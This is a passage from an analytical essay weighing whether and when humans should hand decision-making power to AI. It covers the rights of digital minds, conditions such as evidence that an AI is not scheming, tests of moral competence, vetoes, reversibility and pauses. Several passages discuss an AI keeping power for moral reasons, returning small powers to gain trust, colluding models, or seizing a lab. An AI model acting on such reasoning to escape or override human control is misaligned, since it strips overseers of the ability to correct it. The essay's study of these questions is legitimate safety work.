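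Williams points out that animals can't argue for themselves, so humans will always act as their trustees, and the only question about our relations with them is how we should treat them. He thinks that a man who saw how to treat women as the only question about his relations with them would already be prejudiced. Humans under AI rule could still argue, but if nobody had to listen, their position would be uncomfortably close to that of well-kept animals. That seems a loss, even if the AIs never made a mistake. A human veto over AI decisions would prevent this loss but might also block good decisions.

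Digital minds complicate this objection, because refusing to hand over power could exclude far more beings than it protects. Suppose there are 1,000 digital minds for each of the 8.2 billion people alive today. Giving every person and digital mind one vote would leave humans with about 0.1% of the total, while letting only humans vote would exclude 8.2 trillion minds. Even if there were only a 1% chance that digital minds deserved the vote, we would be wrongly excluding 82 billion of them in expectation, ten times the number of humans.

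Bentham's Bulldog goes further, since digital minds could eventually outnumber humans by much more than that. If AI rulers would take better care of them than humans would, a handover could greatly benefit billions of beings for every person who lost a say. Even someone who thinks democracy matters in itself would find that hard to refuse. But humans could provide some of the same benefit by passing strong laws against mistreating digital minds.

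The numbers also don't justify every kind of handover. If a few superintelligent AIs made all the important decisions, ordinary digital minds would be disenfranchised as well as humans. Equal political rights would instead mean a much larger electorate, which might or might not choose rulers who are good at moral philosophy. Someone who favours rule by the wisest has to argue that better decisions matter more than having a vote, for digital minds as well as for humans.

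Equal voting would also give power to whoever creates the most minds. If a company could make a billion copies of a loyal system, it could win an election without persuading anyone. Governments could limit copying, count identical copies as one voter, or protect digital minds without giving them the vote at first. They could also postpone the creation of large numbers of digital minds, since minds that don't exist yet aren't being denied a vote. Once trillions existed, humans would have to choose between sharing power with them through equal voting and ruling them without their consent.

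## Whether waiting would lead to a better choice

Postponing the creation of digital minds would help only if people later decided more wisely how to treat them. The same condition applies to the handover as a whole. The fourth premise in the case for waiting is that a delay makes a better choice likely enough to justify waiting. Someone can accept the other three premises, that a delay loses little, that futures differ greatly and that values last, and still want to move soon because they expect people to waste the extra time.

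### Keeping the choice open

Christiano preferred aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that would probably make a good successor. People with an aligned AI can keep thinking and still hand the future to something stranger later, whereas an unaligned AI that took control might never give it back. A commenter on Barnett's essay worried that a fairly weak system could end humanity or lock in something bad, which would prevent more capable AIs from ever building something better.

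Another commenter, citing option value, argued against Barnett that even if total utilitarians have no reason to prefer human values, they should support alignment work and perhaps a pause, because people who later learned that AIs have valuable lives could still let them spread through space. Barnett replied that this arbitrarily favours the values of the human species. If the present generation waits, later humans will replace it, and if it doesn't, AIs might, so he doesn't regard delay as neutral. One of his critics pointed out that keeping an option open is worth something to you only if the people who will hold it see things roughly as you do and will choose reasonably.

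Suppose that a handover today would lead to a future of 20% quality. If people instead keep control for 20 years, they might then choose a good successor and reach 60%. Otherwise, they never hand over control, and the future reaches 10%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting is better only if the chance of a good choice is above about 21%. If people who never handed over would also reach 20%, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how well humans would do if they never handed over.

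A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* was fairly hopeful that waiting would lead to a better choice. People who kept control could always create AIs with the preferences they wanted later, and the critic expected people with a similar outlook to have substantial power. The critic added that anyone who shared Barnett's low expectations of both humans and unaligned AIs should be excited to campaign for humanity to give most resources to an AI successor with broadly reasonable moral views. People would have to be able to agree on those views without knowing how they themselves would fare. Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to this.

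### Six conditions for a handover

A reflective AI revises its values in response to moral argument and doesn't keep a fixed set. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to such systems, but only after the systems meet six conditions:

1. People have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming. The evidence could be friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved, or research that reads its motives from its internal workings.
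2. It is good at philosophy and wants to find moral truths. It sometimes holds views that people don't, and it changes its mind when it meets new evidence.
3. It doesn't want to lock in its present values unless it has a strong reason to think them correct.
4. Its preferences are coherent, and change only for good reasons.
5. It is intelligent enough for the decisions it receives. A slight advantage over humans might justify giving it some important decisions, but only an immense one would justify giving it most of them.
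6. It has a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and humans have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it.

A system with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would have only about a 26% chance of meeting all six. The chances probably aren't independent, since intelligence should help with philosophy and coherence. But the first two conditions can conflict. A commenter asked whether an AI that discovered human values were wrong would become misaligned and have a reason to take control. The conflict is less serious if the AI can disagree openly and still accept a refusal, so people would need evidence that it accepts refusals even when it is sure it is right.

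The case for handing over to a system that passes is that it could be more virtuous, intelligent and faster than people. Developers can try to make an AI moral, whereas evolution didn't select humans for morality. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's models are already nicer and more reflective than people, and would usually prefer the decisions of Anthropic's Claude to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. Superintelligence would bring difficult problems, such as how to share out space without wasting it in competition, or how to stop a small group that could threaten a whole civilisation. Some of these threats might develop faster than any human can decide how to respond.

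### Reflection or today's values

People could instead hand the future to an AI that applied only today's values. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would repeat the errors that every society makes without noticing. For example, almost all sentient beings are wild animals, and most people have never thought about whether these animals' suffering matters. Such an AI could extend the same neglect to other planets, or to digital minds.

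The essay puts the expected gains from avoiding such errors very high. It predicts that a well-executed handover to reflective superintelligence would lead to the best world if there are moral facts, and to a good compromise if there are none. Without a handover, it predicts an unguided world worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise.

Some people prefer their ethics unsystematic and may fear that reflection would force their values into a tidy theory with horrifying results. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if rationality requires coherence, these people should welcome the change, and if it doesn't, an AI that was good at philosophy would have no reason to insist on it. This assumes the AI would judge the importance of coherence correctly, but training that rewarded consistent answers might bias it toward tidy theories whether or not they were better.

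Anthropic tries to allow for this kind of uncertainty in its description of the character it wants Claude to have, a description Bentham's Bulldog praises. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a universally binding ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. A reflective AI would then have something to follow in every case, but it would still have to work out which case applied.

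### When a system is good enough

Bentham's Bulldog mainly discusses whether to hand the future to AI, and says less about when. The six conditions imply some waiting, since current systems fail at least one of them. But Bentham's Bulldog is also wary of short-term measures against a handover, because they lower the odds that one ever happens.

That danger can cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose an early handover has a 30% chance of leading to the compromise world, worth 10 units, and otherwise leads to the unguided world, worth 1. Its expected value is 3.7. If waiting raises the chance to 40%, the expected value is 4.6, a gain of 24%, which could justify a wait of about 22 years at a hazard of 1% a year. But if waiting also carries a 25% chance that people never hand over at all, the chance of the compromise world falls back to 30% and the gain disappears.

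Bentham's Bulldog expects that even an upgraded Claude that couldn't solve ethics would make better high-stakes decisions than humans. If so, AI could reach that standard fairly soon. But being better than humans isn't enough reason to hand over immediately. Suppose permanent human control would reach 10% quality, this year's best AI 15%, and next year's 16%. Next year's AI would be nearly 7% better than this year's, so by the break-even rule people should wait another year unless the hazard is extremely high. People should compare each system with the next one they could choose, and hand over when the improvement is too small to justify the risk of waiting.

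The AI systems of mid-2026 seemed far from meeting the six conditions. Bentham's Bulldog wrote in June that current AIs lack consistent, stable preferences, struggle with long tasks and state falsehoods as fact. An AI with these faults shouldn't control a legal system, however good its advice is.

### How to check a better judge

People can tell that a chess program plays better than they do because it wins, but moral philosophy has no equivalent test. The researcher Wei Dai worries that people may be unable to check moral competence that exceeds their own. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. A commenter on the essay objected that philosophers don't agree on population ethics, so nobody could write the answer key. Surveying philosophers would also partly measure how persuasive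 the AI was.

Asking the AI doesn't solve the problem. Bentham's Bulldog would let AI determine whether there are any moral truths, but only after people had some assurance that it was good at philosophy, so the result depends on how reliable that assurance is. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that greater intelligence may not lead to better moral answers if scaling up AI only helps it work out things that people can verify.

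Christiano has described a similar difficulty in physics. An AI proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up everything that can only be achieved by relying on such arguments. With the accelerator, they would at least find out whether it works, but they may never learn whether an AI's plan for distant galaxies was a good one.

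Some parts of moral reasoning are easier to check. Testers could give an AI two versions of an argument, one sound and one with a subtle mistake. An AI that changed its mind equally readily in both cases would be easily led rather than reflective. Testers could also train a system only on writing from before 1700 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. Passing would suggest that it could go beyond the morality of its sources, though some of those sources already criticised slavery. Passing would also show only that the system could reach conclusions that people now accept, and it is more important to test whether it can correct mistakes that people still make.

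Agreement between different AIs is another possible check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan before acting, so that no one company could promote its own interests, while human and AI investigators look for collusion. If each model had a 20% chance of approving a bad plan, and their errors were independent, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If training on similar data had given them the same blind spots, the chance could be as high as 20%. Companies would therefore have to build their models in quite different ways for agreement to be good evidence that a plan is sound.

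Better tests could justify a long wait even if the AI systems didn't improve. Suppose one candidate in ten would produce a future of 50% quality, and the others only 5%. If a test passes 95% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones, about 35% of those that pass are good, and the expected quality of the future is about 21%. If further research cut the share of bad candidates that passed to 5%, about 68% of those that passed would be good, and expected quality would rise to about 36%. That improvement could justify a wait of about 55 years at a hazard of 1% a year. But if bad candidates got better at imitating good ones as fast as the tests improved, waiting would gain nothing.

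One commenter would not accept any such test until an AI had shown virtue while facing real pain and possible extinction, because a being with no body and nothing to lose may not grasp what is at stake. Another replied that people's intuitions about stakes are often biased or close to nonsense. Both could be right, since an AI might need some grasp of what suffering is like and still do better without fearing for itself as humans do.

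### Whether humans could take power back

The more reliably people could reverse a handover, the weaker the case for waiting would be. Suppose today's best system would reach 20% quality and a system available in ten years would reach 40%. If people who handed over today had a 90% chance of being able to switch to the better system later, the expected long-run quality would be 38%. Waiting would raise that by about 5%, to 40%. At a hazard of 1% a year, a ten-year wait must raise quality by 10.5% to break even, so the early handover would be better. At 0.1%, the early handover would be better only if the switch had at least about a 98% chance of working.

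Probably no one could be that certain. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human power can be hard to reverse too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, leaving power with humans, who might later hand it to AI, isn't obviously safer than giving it to AI, which might later hand it back. But humans who decide to hand over power need only a willing AI, whereas humans who want it back would need the consent of much more intelligent systems that ran the infrastructure and that no court could force to comply.

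Bentham's Bulldog would train AIs to be very concerned about lock-in, and reports that when asked, current models already seem more concerned about it than most humans. But a reflective AI could have a moral reason to keep power, for example if it expected humans to mistreat trillions of digital minds. A handover is reversible only if the AI would give power back even when convinced that doing so was a terrible mistake. An AI that would do this isn't free to act on all its moral conclusions, so people have to choose between full reversibility and the full benefits of reflection.

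People could test a handover by letting an AI run a port or a hospital for a year and then taking back control. This would catch a system that openly resisted giving up control, but not one that returned small powers in order to be trusted with larger ones. Handing over power in stages, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, would at least limit what people could lose before they discovered a mistake.

### Whether a veto helps

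Humans could also let AI make decisions but keep a veto, which Bentham's Bulldog accepts for a while. In chess, a human and a program together could once beat a stronger program, and human advice may improve AI decisions for a similar period. Later, a human veto could be like letting a beginner overrule the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest chess players in history.

The essay also argues that people would block the most important moral corrections. People readily fix the errors they don't mind fixing, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they most want to keep. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, carry on as before. If past societies had consulted an AI, they would plausibly have dropped some of their worst practices and kept others. Bentham's Bulldog expects us to do the same, and doubts that human judgement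 will improve enough by itself before the future is settled.

Whether a veto helps depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much damage its errors do. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are bad. If humans block 40% of the bad proposals and 5% of the good ones, they stop 20 bad proposals and lose about 48 good ones. The veto is worth keeping if the harm from an average bad proposal would be more than about 2.4 times the benefit from an average good one. If only one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the harm would have to be more than about 125 times the benefit.

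A single irreversible disaster could easily be 125 times as important as an ordinary success. A veto over a few irreversible acts, such as starting a war or sending the first probes to other galaxies, may therefore be worth keeping long after a veto over everything has become harmful. These acts are also less likely to need an instant decision. But the veto is worth little if people stop using it, as the committee does in Kokotajlo's scenario.

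The comparison with chess also assumes that humans and AI agree on what counts as winning. If they disagree about values, a moral realist can treat the AI as the better judge. But for a subjectivist, a human objection that survives reflection is a reason to think the decision is bad by human standards, however clever the AI is.

### What extra time would buy

An extra year of waiting is probably worth much more after people have built a powerful system than before. Bostrom sums up his advice to build quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists, but then they can examine its behaviour under controlled conditions, expand its abilities slowly, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects safety work to progress very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and then much more slowly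 as researchers run out of easier problems.

The example in the table uses Bostrom's order of stages, but the risk figures are invented. The risk that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at 20% when the system first exists.

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Risk at the end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests on the real system | 3 months | 10% | 40 points |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 5% | 5 points |
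| Slower progress | 5 years | 3% | 0.4 points |
| Basic research | 10 years | 2.7% | 0.03 points |

Someone who cares only about people alive today would stop waiting after about 15 months, when risk starts falling by less than the 0.8 points a year that Barnett's calculation requires. A total utilitarian who faced a background hazard of 0.1% a year would wait another five years. If the hazard were 1% a year, both would stop after 15 months. Although these two moral views can disagree by decades about when to launch, they differ by a few years at most in this example, because safety research stops reducing risk by much.

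In the example, two extra years of work on the finished system would cut the risk by about 15 percentage points, while two extra years beforehand, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, would cut it by less than 4. Bostrom even finds that in many of his scenarios, reaching AGI sooner than planned is best because rapid safety progress then starts earlier. But he considers only people alive today, who lose something with every year of delay. A total utilitarian has little reason to speed up the approach, because both periods of research reduce the risk and a few years of delay lose almost nothing. Speeding up would also leave less time to prepare the institutions that must decide what to do with the system.

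Pausing to study a complete AI system before deploying it also carries risks, because the system may already be able to seize control of the laboratory. Bostrom adds that systems close to AGI could make the outside world more dangerous just when people wanted to pause, for example by helping people make new biological weapons or by raising the stakes between rival states.

He also considers what people should do if they don't know how risky their system is. In this model, the risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

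These tests are good at detecting terrible systems and bad at comparing fairly safe ones. Before the first test, the estimated risk averages 50%. A single pass would lower that estimate to about 20% without any change in the system. But to become 95% confident that a system had a 10% risk rather than a 20% risk, starting from even odds, people would need to see it pass about 25 times in a row. A decision that could affect billions of years may well depend on differences of that size.

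Progress on technical safety can also be easier to measure than progress on moral questions. People could read a finished reflective AI's arguments and watch how it changed its mind, but they might argue for centuries about whether it was right. It could reasonably take a few years to establish that a system isn't scheming, but a wait for philosophers to agree about population ethics might never end.

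### How pauses go wrong

Even if a perfect pause would help, a real one could leave people with a worse choice. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which this might happen. They include the following:

- **Bad timing.** A pause that comes too early looks pointless, and people refuse to pause again when it would help.
- **Worse developers.** Work moves to secret programmes or less cooperative states. If the rules exempt national security, it moves to the military, with less public oversight.
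- **A sudden jump.** Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends.
- **Political damage.** Campaigns for a pause make AI a polarising issue, some supporters turn violent, and companies close ranks against safety researchers.
- **Too much control.** Governments build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes.

The jump could be very large. If better chips and algorithms doubled what developers could do with a given budget every year, then after a five-year pause in building new systems, developers could do 32 times as much with the same budget. People would also have missed the chance to get used to the weaker systems in between.

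A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to go swimming but keeps hesitating at the edge of the cold water. People might postpone the launch every time the date arrives, and they could do so rationally. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group will have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades.

How likely these failures are depends partly on who imposes the pause. A company with a technical lead could use that lead for extra safety work. This kind of pause needs no new bureaucracy and ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom thinks current leads last only a few months. In the example above, a company with a three-month lead could complete the first tests but would miss the year of fast progress that follows. A government could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of militarising AI or keeping the ban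 too long. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but if it worked everywhere, nobody would be left to restart development.

Bostrom sees more promise in limited agreements. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, either one would fall behind by stopping alone, but both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that the biggest data centres were idle. He also notes that a failed campaign for a pause could do some good by increasing funding for safety work. He doesn't claim that his analysis supports any particular policy.

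The drop in quality from a badly managed pause can matter more than the direct loss from the delay. Suppose a handover today would reach 20% quality, and a two-year pause would raise this to 25% if managed well but lower it to 15% if managed badly. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of managing it well is at least just over 50%. If a badly managed pause lowered quality only to 19%, a chance of just over 17% would be enough.

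Several of these problems concern a halt to AI development. If people kept building AI and delayed only the handover, capabilities wouldn't jump when the delay ended, and developers would have less reason to move abroad. But more capable systems would be available throughout the delay, and governments and companies would be tempted to let them make more decisions.

### Who would choose in the meantime

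Waiting leaves the choice with whoever holds power when the wait ends, and that might be a small group. Bentham's Bulldog expects people who seek power to try to control the AI that will control the future. He suggests building that AI through an international project, or limiting who may create very influential systems with rules as strict as those that stop private groups from building nuclear weapons. Until such rules exist, every year of waiting gives a company or government another chance to use obedient AI to seize power.

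A commenter on the essay thought a handover would make this danger permanent. Anyone who could rewrite the AI's mind could rule through it, and would capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI under the control of a state or company presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so it wouldn't qualify for a handover. The commenter answered that its owners could make it virtuous, then rewrite it once it had won power. Even a 0.1% chance of this each year would add up to about 50% over 700 years.

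Before any handover, people would need to make sure that no small group could rewrite the AI. But people couldn't correct an AI that turned out badly if nobody could rewrite it. Requiring many independent institutions to approve any change might be a workable compromise, though a group that won control of enough of them could still rewrite the AI.

People could also lose the choice without anyone seizing it. Competition rewards organisations that let AI make decisions it makes better and faster than humans do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the long run this pressure will probably make some kind of handover inevitable. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 3% chance that a power grab or unplanned delegation takes the choice away, and that the resulting future has only 5% quality. The chance of losing the choice within ten years would then be about 26%. If a handover today would lead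 to a future of 20% quality, a planned handover after ten years would have to lead to one of about 25% to make the wait worthwhile, even if waiting carried no other risks.

Some preparations would help whether or not people kept control of the timing. Bentham's Bulldog wants developers to give AI systems good character and an interest in moral reflection now, and not just rules to follow, so that an unplanned handover would at least hand power to better systems. He also wants faster progress on AI that can help with the largest strategic questions, so that people have wise advice when they make the critical decisions. Both would improve an early handover as well as a late one, and if they improved the early one more, they would weaken the case for waiting.
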